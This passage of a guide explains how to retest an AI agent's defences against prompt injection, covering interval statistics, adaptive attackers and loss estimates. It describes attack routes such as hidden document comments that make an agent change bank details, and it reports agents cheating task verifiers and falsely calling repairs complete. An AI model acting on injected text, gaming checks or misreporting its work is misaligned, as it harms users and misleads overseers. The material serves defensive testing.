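Those figures also show that the right interval depends on what the result is meant to describe, a point that *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) makes explicitly. NIST's summary of the paper, *New Report*, defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on the particular questions in a test and "generalized accuracy" as performance on the wider population of similar questions. In the coding tests, repeating the same 128 tasks four times each would typically move the score by about one percentage point. Drawing 128 new tasks would move it by about three, if the tasks are independent.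 The formula that treats all 512 runs as independent gives 1.75 points, which is too high for the first purpose and too low for the second.

A company can use the narrower interval to judge whether the fixes stopped these 40 attacks. It needs the wider interval to judge whether they stop other attacks of the same class, and most readers of a retest will assume they are looking at the wider one.

Extra runs of the same scenarios reduce only the uncertainty that comes from the agent's inconsistency. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to certain, answering each question twice instead of once cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. Four answers cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. If the testers can do another 200 runs, running 40 new scenarios five times each will usually reduce the uncertainty more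 than running the 40 old ones five more times. Five more runs per old scenario would also change the measure from ASR@5 to ASR@10.

Testers also need to count successes and attempts in the same unit. Kaur describes a model card for Claude 2 that reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. The model had answered each prompt five times, and the card did not include the number of harmful responses out of the 1,640 total. A reader can calculate an interval for the rate per prompt, about 0.3% to 3.1%, but not for the rate per response.

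### Scenarios that share a technique

Scenarios can be correlated with one another too. If four of them use the same technique with different wording, a fix that stops one may well stop all four.

Drawing many test cases from a few sources can make a score much less precise. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, gave a small model school arithmetic problems generated from templates. When each set of 100 problems came from 100 templates, the score varied between sets with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When each set contained ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Ordinary 95% intervals did not widen to match, and contained the true score only 51% of the time. The size of the effect depends on how the test cases are grouped. Results for variants of one template had a correlation of about 0.74, while the median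 for coding tasks from the same software project was only 0.03.

Nobody has measured *r* for attack techniques across many agents, but there are reasons to expect it to matter. Within a single test set, Damianakis and Psounis found that pairs of attack templates using the same techniques fell into the same cluster of similar texts 98% of the time, compared with 39% for other pairs. *MemForm* (2026), a test set for attacks on agents' memory, calculates its intervals by resampling whole cases because many of its queries came from the same families.

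Suppose class D's 40 scenarios use only ten techniques, with four scenarios each. If scenarios with the same technique always give the same result, the effective number of scenarios is 40 ÷ (1 + 3 × 1) = 10, and the upper bound after zero successes rises from 7.2% to 26%. The table shows the upper bounds when results within a technique are only partly correlated.

| Correlation *r* within a technique | Effective number of scenarios | Upper bound from the effective number | Upper bound from a beta-binomial model |
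|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 0.2 | 25 | 11% | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 17% | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% | 26% |

Kaur advises against putting the effective number into the exact formula, because the number is an approximation for variances and is often not a whole number. A beta-binomial model is more principled. It gives each technique its own success rate and uses *r* to set how widely the rates differ. In this example, putting the effective number into the exact formula errs on the side of caution, so it is adequate for a first estimate.

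The testers cannot estimate *r* from class D's own results, because all 40 outcomes are the same and so there is no variation within or between techniques to compare. They have to take *r* from somewhere else, most obviously the baseline. If the eight scenarios broken on the baseline came from two techniques that each worked in all four of their scenarios, and the other eight techniques never worked, then *r* was 1 on the baseline and the bound to report is 26%.

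Qiu's results support borrowing the correlation. On the concentrated sets, widening the intervals with a correlation estimated from other questions raised their coverage to between 93% and 98%. Resampling the ten templates within the set gave only 85% coverage, because ten groups are too few to show how much groups vary. An estimate from class D's ten techniques has the same weakness, which is another reason to use the cautious figure.

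The correlation also affects the paired comparison. In class D, eight scenarios were fixed and none were newly broken, which gives *p* = 0.008 on the exact test. But those eight scenarios use only two techniques, and the same test counted by technique, with two fixed and none newly broken, gives *p* = 0.5. The eight attacks that used to work failed in all their hardened runs, but two techniques are too few to show that the fixes would stop other techniques.

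### Allowing for several classes

If a retest covers four attack classes and each has its own 95% interval, the probability that at least one interval misses its true success rate can be as high as 20%. This limit is the sum of the four 5% error rates, and it holds whether or not the classes are related.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of classes. To be 95% confident in all four intervals at once, the testers calculate each at 98.75%. Class A's interval then widens from 7–29% to 6–34%, and class D's upper bound, counted by technique, rises from 26% to 35%. These wider figures are needed for claims about the whole agent, such as that no class has a remaining rate above some limit. The ordinary interval is enough for a claim about one class that the testers named in advance.

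For the paired tests, Holm's method gives the same protection and loses less statistical power. The testers sort the four *p*-values from smallest to largest, then multiply them by 4, 3, 2 and 1 in that order. If an adjusted value is smaller than the one before it, they raise it to match. *PACE* (2026), an evaluation of a defence for agents, specifies this combination of exact McNemar tests and Holm's correction within each group of related comparisons. It does not pool attack success rates from different test sets, because each set defines success differently.

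The full invented results look like this:

| Attack class (invented) | Broken before and after | Remaining rate and 95% interval | Fixed | Newly broken | *p* after Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sending data out | 28 and 6 | 15% (7% to 29%) | 23 | 1 | 0.00001 |
| B, unauthorised record changes | 20 and 2 | 5% (1% to 17%) | 18 | 0 | 0.00002 |
| C, disclosure of its instructions and tools | 34 and 19 | 47.5% (33% to 63%) | 17 | 2 | 0.001 |
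| D, leaks between users | 8 and 0 | 0% (at most 26%, counted by technique) | 8 | 0 | 0.5, counted by technique |

The rows for A, B and C treat the scenarios as independent, so their intervals are somewhat too narrow if techniques repeat there as well.

Class C passes the significance test easily, but this shows only that the fixes helped, and nearly half its scenarios are still broken. Class D has a perfect score, but there is no good evidence of an improvement that extends to other techniques. A reader who looked at only the *p*-values or only the rates would misjudge one of these classes.

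The correction covers only the comparisons the testers planned. If they search the results afterwards for the technique, document type or user task with the best figures, they will find an impressive result by chance. They can test that result on new scenarios, but they should not report its *p*-value as if they had predicted it.

### What every bound assumes

All these intervals treat the battery as a random sample from a larger population of attacks. Miller states this assumption and describes the population as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. The assumption is hard to meet in a security test, because nobody drew the scenarios at random. Half of the invented battery comes from the first test, where the attacks drew attention because they worked, so class A's baseline rate of 70% probably overstates how often an average attack would have succeeded.

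Separate intervals for the known and held-out attacks are wider than one for the whole battery, because each is based on fewer scenarios. No attacks succeeded in class D's 20 held-out scenarios, but the upper bound on the success rate is still 14%, even if the scenarios are all independent.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that an attack success rate estimates a quantity that the testers must define. The definition includes what counts as success, which goals the attackers have and what resources they can use. If these differ from the real threat, the estimate will be wrong however many scenarios are tested, and the confidence interval won't reflect that error because it covers only random sampling error.

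Kaur illustrates this with an extreme case. Suppose the attacks that work are very rare in the population the test samples but make up most of the attacks the system faces in use. The test will probably find no successful attacks, and its upper bound will be correct for the sampled population but useless for estimating the success rate in use. Without some reason to believe that the two populations are alike, a test in which no attack succeeds puts no limit on that rate.

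Attackers do not choose techniques at random, so testers have reason to doubt that real attacks will resemble their test scenarios. Suppose one in 100 of the available techniques works reliably against the hardened assistant. Testers who ran 40 scenarios, each using a different randomly chosen technique, would miss it 67% of the time and report an upper bound of 7.2%. That bound would be correct, since the true success rate for a random technique is 1%. But an attacker who finds the working technique will use it every time and nearly always succeed.

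## Testing beyond the original attacks

A fixed battery measures how well the hardened agent resists attacks written in advance. A real attacker who fails will try something else, so the testers add two tests to the replay. In a variant test, they take each finding that looks closed and try to cause the same harm by other means. In an adaptive test, they give an attacker the hardened agent, a goal and a stated number of attempts.

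### Variants of a closed finding

Suppose finding 6 for the invented office assistant looks closed. In the original attack, a comment hidden in a shared contract made the assistant change a customer's bank details. The developers installed a document reader that strips out comments, and the recorded attack then failed in all five runs. The testers next try variations of it.

| What changes | Variant of finding 6 (invented) | What a success would show |
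|---|---|---|
| Wording | The comment makes the same request in other words | The fix recognises particular text |
| Place in the file | The request sits in a footnote or a table cell | The fix covers comments only |
| Carrier | The file arrives as an email attachment | The assistant opens attachments with the old reader |
| Tool | The request names another tool that can edit customer records | User confirmation covers only one tool |
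| Cause of the harm | The user asks for a record change, and the document supplies a false account number | The assistant trusts data from outside documents |

The testers aim each variant at a particular repair, whereas they wrote the held-out attacks before seeing how the hardened agent responds. As in the replay, they run each variant on both the hardened agent and the baseline. If any variant succeeds against the hardened agent, the testers reopen the finding.

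Variant tests are better at finding gaps than at ruling them out. Even if ten independent variant attacks all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate of such variants is 26%, and variants of one finding are rarely independent.

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a repair stops one attack but leaves another open. AI agents wrote exploits and patches for five software environments whose flaws had no published solutions. These were ordinary software flaws, not prompt injections. After the original exploit had stopped working, at least one other exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals (18%), each a period in which the software did not change between tests.

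Some intervals were measured when the defending agent was halfway through its work, and many came from the same sessions, so the 18% is not a failure rate for finished patches. It could also be too low, since the researchers could count only the exploits they tried.

The same study ran contests in which the attacking agent could read each patch. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. But a round also counted as a win for the attacker if the patch failed to build or broke the software's normal functions. The researchers reviewed the patches in detail for only five rounds. In one of those five, a test confirmed that the patch had stopped the original exploit, but the attacker then read the patch and later made a successful attack.

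The agents' reports of success were also unreliable. In 12 repair records from the five environments, the agent said the repair was complete, but nine of those repairs received less than full marks. When a developer or coding agent reports that a finding is fixed, the fix should therefore still be tested.

Repairs often miss an attack because the same weakness has several independent causes. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined the programs that mark AI agents' work on test tasks. They found that an agent could get full marks by cheating on 323 of the 1,968 tasks. One task allowed three unrelated ways to cheat, and blocking any one left the other two open.

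Training a model on known attacks can leave similar gaps. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on static attacks and on attacks generated by RL-Hammer. Attacks like those in the training data succeeded less often afterwards, but the success rate for one family of attacks left out of the training rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The rise is small, but the training gave no protection against that family.

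### Giving the attacker the hardened agent

Variants still depend on what the testers think of in advance, whereas adaptive attacks can change during the test.

The best-known evidence for such tests comes from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model. For each defence, they picked the attack method they thought most likely to work. These adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the defences' own papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

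MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist injected instructions, let through 2% of the static attacks in AgentDojo, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Attack success rates rose from as low as 1% to above 95% against spotlighting, which marks text by whether it is trusted, and sandwiching, which repeats the user's task. The filter PIGuard did better than the other filters, but attacks still got past it 71% of the time.

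These results show that a defence can have a low static score and still give almost no protection. They don't show how difficult the attacks were, because the researchers wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all and deliberately put no tight limit on computing power. They also tested most defences one at a time, on models from 2025 or earlier. A fully hardened agent combines several layers of defence around a model that may be more resistant, so a company cannot assume that its own agent would fail 90% of the time.

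He et al. found a smaller gap. They compared the most successful static attack with the most successful adaptive attack against each of seven defences and an undefended model. On Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. The gap on Llama-3.1-8B was 11.5 points, so the average for the two models was 15.8 points.

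Part of that gap may come from the choice of test cases. The static attacks ran on 420 cases. Running the adaptive attacks on all of them would have cost too much, so they ran on a subset of 40 that the researchers describe as vulnerable. Static attacks might also have done better on those 40. A retest should give the adaptive attacker the same scenarios as the replay.

Defences don't always collapse under adaptive tests. RETA, a defence developed by He and colleagues, trains the model to check that each action follows from the user's task. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded against it more than 10% of the time, and the average success rates on the two models were 2.92% and 3.75%. The developers reported these figures themselves, so an outside attacker might do better.

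### How the attacker's strength changes the result

The result of an adaptive test depends on both the attacker and the agent, so a stronger attacker can change it even if the agent stays the same. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) showed this in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They built an attacker from 16 copies of a model that work in teams and share notes. Together, the copies could make up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios.

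The table shows how Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model they tested, did as the defender.

| Attacking model | Attempts counted per scenario | Scenarios in which Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash or 3.8 Flash | 150 | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 66% |

A company that tested only with the Flash models would have reported a perfect score. (A further comparison in the same study gives 99.1% against Gemini 3.8 Flash, which hardly changes the picture.)

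The attempt budget affected the result as much as the choice of attacker. Gemini 4 Argon broke 13 scenarios in its first 150 attempts and another 21 in the remaining 170, leaving 66% unbroken. Successes had not slowed when the budget ran out, so the defender's resistance had not settled at that level. With 100 scenarios, the 95% interval for the share broken at full budget is about 25% to 44%.

Two features of the design limit how far these results apply to a product. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences outside the model, so the results describe the model alone. They also gave the attacker harmless goals. In one scenario, the user books a tutor and the attacker wants the agent to log a set of vital signs. Harmless goals test whether a model ignores planted instructions, separately from whether it recognises danger. A model that agrees to log a blood pressure reading might still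 refuse to mail out a customer list, so attacks with harmful goals could succeed less often. However, Kurakin and colleagues point out that an attacker can sometimes assemble a harmful result from steps that each look harmless.

The study also tested an attacker that learns from one scenario to the next. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, an attacker that started every scenario without a record of past successes failed to break 35% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker could record each successful strategy and use it in later scenarios, only 5% remained unbroken. A test that resets the attacker for every scenario may therefore greatly underestimate the risk from somebody who studies one company's agent for a month.

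### When the attacker helped to make the fix

Developers increasingly use automated attackers to fix defences as well as test them, which complicates the retest. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to write prompt injections, then used its attacks in training GPT-5.6. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) tested the resulting model in several ways.

They first replayed attacks that people had written for Gray Swan's public competition. All of them failed, and the one recorded success was a marking error. When GPT-Red searched for new attacks in the same kind of scenario, it succeeded in just under 4% of attempts. The search ran without OpenAI's system-level protections, so this rate overstates how exposed the finished products are.

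GPT-5.6 resisted fewer attacks when they were chosen to be difficult. The researchers trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held whole datasets and all agentic coding out of training. In these tests, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. An average attack would succeed less often, but the perfect score in the replay did not indicate that so many of these would work.

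OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports a much lower failure rate for GPT-5.6, 0.05%, on direct prompt injections, in which the attacker types the message to the model. But GPT-5.6 had been trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so the figure is mostly evidence that the training worked against that attacker. If the invented assistant's developers use an automated attacker to make their fixes, the testers need a different one for the retest.

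OpenAI reports that GPT-Red broke 84% of scenarios on the older GPT-5.1, while people broke 13%. The 84% cannot be compared with the 4% for GPT-5.6, which is a share of attempts rather than scenarios.

### Repairing once or repeatedly

An adaptive test produces new findings, which the developers will want to fix. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared repairing verifiers once with repeated rounds of attack and repair. Verifiers are the programs that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task. An attack succeeded if an agent got full marks without doing the task.

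For the single repair, an attacking model made up to 45 attempts on an unchanged version of each verifier and collected up to 15 successful attacks. A second model then repaired the verifier once. In the repeated version, the attacker started again on the repaired verifier after each accepted fix, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then had a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, which could read the verifiers' code, attack the repaired verifiers on 102 tasks.

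| State of the verifiers | Attempts in which Opus 5 cheated successfully | Honest attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Before these repairs | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| One repair, checked against honest solutions | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| One repair, unchecked | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| Repeated repair, checked | 63.1% | 91.2% |

The unchecked single repair stopped more attacks than the checked one, but it also rejected more of the honest solutions. Repeated repair stopped more attacks than either and still accepted most honest solutions. One reason is that attacks collected in advance all target the old version, so a single repair based on them can miss weaknesses that remain in the new one. In one task, the single repair left the verifier relying on a component that a cheating agent could replace. Opus 5 broke that version in all three attempts and the repeatedly repaired version in none.

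The gains shrank with each round of repair. Opus 5 cheated successfully in 76.8% of its attempts after two rounds, 72.9% after five, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after 15. Many rounds of repair therefore do not guarantee a secure system.

The same process exists for AI agents, although verifiers differ from office assistants and their flaws include ordinary programming errors as well as failures of judgement. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a cycle in which an automated attacker finds a new kind of attack on the company's browser agent, and developers then retrain the model and adjust the protections around it. OpenAI expects to continue this cycle indefinitely because it thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

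A retest should report the figure from the last round, when the testers have frozen the new configuration and given an attacker a fresh budget.

### What replay is still good for

Nasr and colleagues argue that static tests create a false sense of security, and that defences against which attacks almost never succeed in public tests are often among the easiest to break. If so, a company might reasonably stop replaying the original attacks and spend the money on adaptive ones.

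Retesting with old attacks can give a reassuring result that doesn't cover new ones. In Anthropic's browser tests of Claude Opus 5 with safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 environments. If the environments are independent, the 95% upper bound on the share where an attack would succeed is 2.3%. But Anthropic seems to have reused older attacks, so that bound applies only to similar attacks, not to ones developed directly against Opus 5 and its current safeguards.

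Because the attacks stayed the same, the results show the separate effects of the newer model and the safeguards. The newer model cut the success rate without safeguards from 31.5% to 3.70%, and the safeguards stopped the remaining attacks. An adaptive attacker would have written different attacks for each version, so part of any difference could have come from the attacker's luck or skill.

Outsiders also find it hard to check results from adaptive attacks. Kurakin and colleagues note that few developers of adaptive attackers publish their code or attacking models, because they worry about misuse. Two companies that each report a 10% attack success rate may have tested against attackers of very different strength.

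Replay also takes far fewer runs. For the invented assistant's class A, it takes 200 runs per configuration, while 150 adaptive attempts in each of 40 scenarios could take 6,000. The company can therefore replay the battery after every update, and would quickly notice if an update had switched off the mail filter. If it relied on an adaptive test twice a year, that fault could go unnoticed for months.

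Nasr and colleagues are right that blocking every replayed attack is little evidence that a system can withstand an attacker who responds to the fixes. Even an adaptive test in which no attack succeeds shows only that a particular attacker found nothing within a particular budget. But replay remains the better way to measure change between versions.

### Specifying the attacker

An adaptive success rate means little without a description of the attacker. The testers write one before the test begins.

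| Item | Entry for the invented assistant's class A test |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | The list of tools, the standing instructions and a description of every protection, but not the filter's exact thresholds |
| Feedback after each attempt | The assistant's reply and actions, but not its reasoning |
| Access | The same place to plant text as in the replay, and nothing else |
| Attacker | A named model with its exact version and settings, supervised by two experienced testers; no part in the remediation |
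| Budget | 150 attempts per scenario, where an attempt is one planted text and one run |
| Learning | The attacker may use lessons from earlier scenarios |
| Stopping rule | Stop at the first confirmed success or after 150 attempts, with no extensions |
| Success check | The same check of the mail server as in the replay |

An attack's success rate can depend heavily on what the attacker knows about the defence. MELON is a defence that runs the agent a second time to look for suspicious actions. Nasr and colleagues' attack on it succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge. In the verifier study, Opus 5 succeeded in 12.1% of attempts on the final version with no hints, 5.2% with a list of publicly known exploits, and 63.1% when it could read the code. The list probably lowered the success rate because it directed the attacker towards routes that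 the repairs had closed.

Security testers usually assume that the attacker knows how the system is designed, since a protection that depends on secrecy fails once someone reveals the secret. The invented assistant could itself reveal parts of its design to an attacker, because nearly half the class C scenarios still make it disclose its instructions or tools.

It can make sense to give testers more access than a real attacker would have. OpenAI lets its internal attacker read the browser agent's reasoning, which outsiders cannot see, to help it find flaws before they do. When Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked Gemini 4 Argon, the defender resisted in all 100 scenarios when its reasoning was hidden, but in only 92 when the attacker could see it. Zeng and colleagues also found that repairs were much weaker when the attacker could not see the verifier's code during repair. Opus 5 then succeeded in 91.2%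 of attempts on the final version, compared with 63.1% when the code had been visible. But a rate measured with extra access overstates what an outsider could do, so testers should label it clearly.

Results also depend on whether people or software carry out the attacks. On a selection of Nasr and colleagues' scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in a competition collectively succeeded in every scenario. Few companies can recruit hundreds of attackers, and automated attackers have improved since. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-Red broke far more scenarios than people had, although Wallace and colleagues warn that people may still find kinds of attack that it would not try. Using a model alongside experienced testers provides some of the benefits of each.

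An attacker may be able to build a copy of the agent and practise in private, so the number of attempts in a test may not match the number of emails sent to the company. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description and a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on the simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals against the real agent, including a price cut to $0.50. If the invented assistant uses a model and framework that anybody can rent or download, a limit on suspicious emails will not limit the attacker to a few attempts.

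Allowing more attempts per scenario also increases the effect of scoring errors. Suppose the success check wrongly reports a success in one of every 1,000 failed attempts. Over 150 attempts, a scenario in which no attack succeeds has a 14% chance of being counted as broken. In a class of 40 such scenarios, that would add five or six false successes. An attacker that learns from the check may also learn to fool it. Nasr and colleagues therefore inspected all their successful attacks by hand, and the invented assistant's testers should do the same before they stop work on a scenario.

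The stopping rule keeps the testers' expectations from biasing the result. Without it, they might give up early on scenarios that look difficult, or allow extra attempts where the attacker seems close. If a scenario survives all 150 attempts, the testers record it as "not broken within 150 attempts", since the next attempt might have worked.

### The office assistant's adaptive test

In the invented results for class A, the adaptive attacker breaks 14 of the 40 scenarios on the hardened agent within 150 attempts, compared with six in the replay. The rate is 35%, with a 95% interval from 22% to 50% if the scenarios are independent. They are probably not, because the attacker could reuse a strategy that had worked, so the interval should probably be wider.

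Some of the increase could come from making more attempts rather than from adapting the attacks. An attack that works 2% of the time has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but a 95% chance in 150. To separate the two effects, the testers also repeat each recorded attack 150 times without changing it.

| Attempts per scenario (class A, hardened, invented) | Broken by repeating the recorded attack | Broken by the adaptive attacker |
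|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 25 | 8 | 8 |
| 75 | 9 | 12 |
| 150 | 9 | 14 |

The adaptive attacker succeeded in 14 scenarios, including all nine where repetition succeeded. Repetition alone therefore explains three of the eight extra scenarios, and the attacker succeeded in the other five only because it changed its approach. Wallace and colleagues also found that an attacker who could see the result of each attempt succeeded more often than one who made the same number of attempts independently.

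The repeated attack produces no new successes after 75 attempts, but the adaptive attacker is still finding them. The testers should publish the whole table so that readers who expect a more persistent attacker can see that 35% may be too low.

The baseline also needs testing with the adaptive attacker. Suppose the attacker breaks 37 of the 40 scenarios there. The fixes then reduce the number of broken scenarios from 37 to 14, or by 62%, compared with a fall from 28 to six, or 79%, in the replay. They help considerably in both tests, but the replay overstates how well they work. If the budget allows, the testers can also repeat the layer-removal runs with the adaptive attacker, since a layer that seemed redundant against old attacks may help stop new ones.

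The testers then run each of the 14 successful attacks 20 more times on the hardened agent, without adding the results to the count. Ten work in at least half of the repeats, and the other four only occasionally. An attacker who had practised in private could expect any of those ten to succeed within one or two emails.

The logs show that in six of the eight scenarios the replay had missed, the assistant sent the data to an address already in the customer database, which the limit on outside recipients allows. An attacker could get around another filter for suspicious wording by rephrasing the request. A rule that lets the assistant send a customer only that customer's own data would block this route however the attacker words the request. The next adaptive test can start by trying to get around that rule.

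## Turning success rates into residual risk and reporting it

After the replay and the adaptive test, the company in the invented office assistant example knows how often each class of attack still succeeds. To decide whether staff can use the assistant, it also needs to estimate how many attacks to expect and how much harm each success would do. The expected number of attacks has to include repeat attempts, because an attacker who fails can usually try again.

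### How success grows with repeated attempts

If every attempt had the same probability *p* of success, and all attempts were independent, the share of scenarios broken within *k* attempts would be:

ASR@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Results for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, show how inaccurate this formula can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the rates Gray Swan measured on its Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, a set of strong attacks taken from a public contest.

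| Attempts | Predicted from the single-attempt rate | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula's estimate is slightly too high at ten attempts and far too high at 100, probably because the 4.7% is an average over targets of very different difficulty. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, the benchmark covers four kinds of harm, from breaching confidentiality to making unauthorised payments, and Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models. Repeated attempts soon break the easy targets, and after that most attempts go to targets that the model resists well.

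A simple hypothetical mix of scenarios reproduces the pattern. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the other 37%. The average success rate is then 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for 100. Other mixes would fit almost as well, so the match does not prove that 37% of the scenarios are safe. For example, if each attempt in a scenario has a 0.1% chance of success, there is a 90% chance that 100 attempts will all fail.

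When scenarios differ in difficulty and attempts within each one are independent, the formula overestimates ASR@*k*. An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than independent attempts would. Testers therefore need to measure the rate at the number of attempts they care about.

The Opus 4.5 figures are out of date, but newer models show the same pattern. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a different Gray Swan benchmark. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time on one attempt and 5.5% within 15 attempts, where the formula predicts 7.2%. For Opus 5, the rates were 0.2% and 2.0%, where the formula predicts 3.0%.

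The number of attempts also changes how useful a defence appears. In February 2026, Anthropic published these results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, with thinking turned on.

| Configuration | At least one success in 1 attempt | At least one success in 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| With safeguards | 9.7% | 57.1% |

The safeguards cut the single-attempt attack success rate by nearly half, but the 200-attempt rate by only about a quarter. The 200-attempt rates match 11 of 14 test cases without safeguards and 8 of 14 with them, so the safeguards protected three more cases from a persistent attacker. VentureBeat contrasts these results with the same model's coding tests, in which no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. Anthropic expects lower rates in real use than in the computer tests, because its attacker was optimised against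 Claude and the model could always find the planted text.

The success rate in CAISI's hijacking tests rose from 57% to 80% when CAISI tried each of five attacks, all with different goals, 25 times. The target was an AgentDojo agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If every attempt had had a 57% chance of success, practically every attack would have succeeded within 25 tries.

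### Equal success rates, unequal harm

The five goals in CAISI's test were:

- sending an innocuous email to a stranger
- downloading and running a malicious script
- sending a two-factor login code to a stranger
- sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was meeting that day
- emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom

An average over this list is a poor measure of risk. CAISI found that theft of the files had a low success rate, but argues that it is too serious to ignore. The malicious script had a high success rate and could enable many other attacks, so it was a priority on both counts. The harmless email matters mainly as a sign that the agent follows instructions from strangers.

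The harm from a successful attack also depends on how long it goes unnoticed. Dziemian describes Gray Swan's competition as a test of whether attackers could hijack an agent without the user noticing. If the hypothetical assistant sends out a customer list and reports only that it has finished the summary, the attacker may be able to repeat the theft for weeks.

### Calculating the expected yearly loss

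For each class, the company multiplies three numbers:

expected yearly loss = exposures per year × success rate per run × cost per success

An exposure is one occasion when the assistant handles an attack of that class. In the invented example, the company estimates the number of exposures and the costs, and the testers supply the success rates. These rates are separate from the earlier invented run counts.

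| Attack class (invented) | Exposures per year | Success rate per run | Cost per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sending data out | 50 | 6% | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| B, unauthorised record changes | 30 | 2% | $15,000 | $9,000 |
| C, disclosure of its instructions and tools | 200 | 30% | $100 | $6,000 |
| D, leaks between users | 5 | None observed; at most 7.2% | $500,000 | At most $180,000 |

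No attack in class D succeeded, so using the measured rate in the formula would give a loss of zero. The calculation instead uses the 95% upper bound of 7.2%. This is a bound on the share of scenarios broken at least once in five runs, but it also limits the average success rate per run, because one run cannot break more scenarios than all five runs together.

The classes rank very differently by loss than by success rate. Class C attacks succeed most often but cost the least. Class A attacks succeed a fifth as often as class C attacks but cost ten times as much. Class D, leaks between users, has the best test result but could still be the most expensive. Its $180,000 is an upper bound and the true loss may be close to zero, so the company should conclude that it knows too little about class D, not that class D is its biggest loss.

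For the same reason, it should not add the four figures together. The first three are estimates and the last is an upper limit, so their sum, $255,000, would be neither an estimate nor an upper limit. The limit also depends on treating the 40 scenarios as independent. Counting by technique gives a more cautious bound of 26%, which raises the limit to $650,000.

### Why the total cannot be precise

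Even the $60,000 estimate for class A is rough. Suppose the 6% comes from 12 successes in 200 runs, and those runs carry as much information as 58 independent ones, as in the earlier example. The 95% interval for the success rate is then about 2% to 15%, which puts the loss between about $20,000 and $150,000.

The number of exposures is even less certain, because nobody knows how many attackers will write to the company next year. If the number could be anywhere from 10 to 250, the loss could range from $4,000 to $750,000, even with the cost fixed at $20,000. The company can improve its estimate by counting the attacks in its mail filter's log, but that count is only a minimum, because the log leaves out any attacks the filter missed.

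Replayed attacks may also succeed far less often than new ones. In CAISI's experiments, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for the model, using some of AgentDojo's office tasks, and tested them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the banking, travel and messaging environments. A company that used 11% in its loss calculation would have underestimated the loss from an attacker with the best new attack by a factor of about seven.

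The calculation must also match the way attackers behave. The table shows three readings of "50" for class A.

| Assumption (class A, invented) | Calculation | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50 attackers send one email each | 50 × 6% × $20,000 | $60,000 |
| 2 attackers send 25 emails each, and each can steal the data only once | 2 × 20% × $20,000 | $8,000 |
| 50 attackers each adapt their attacks over as many as 150 attempts, and each can steal the data only once | 50 × 35% × $20,000 | $350,000 |

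The second row uses the share of scenarios broken within 25 attempts in the earlier results. Multiplying the number of emails by the run rate would overstate the loss here, because an attacker gains little by stealing the same list three times. The third row uses the adaptive result, and multiplying the number of attackers by the run rate would understate the loss in that row.

These ranges are too wide for a budget, but the company can still use them to decide whether to make a fix. It can work out what would have to be true for the fix to pay for itself, which is often much easier than predicting the size of the loss.

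### Deciding what to do about each class

For each class, the company can accept the remaining risk, fix the flaw again, remove the capability that makes the attack possible, or limit the damage a successful attack can do.

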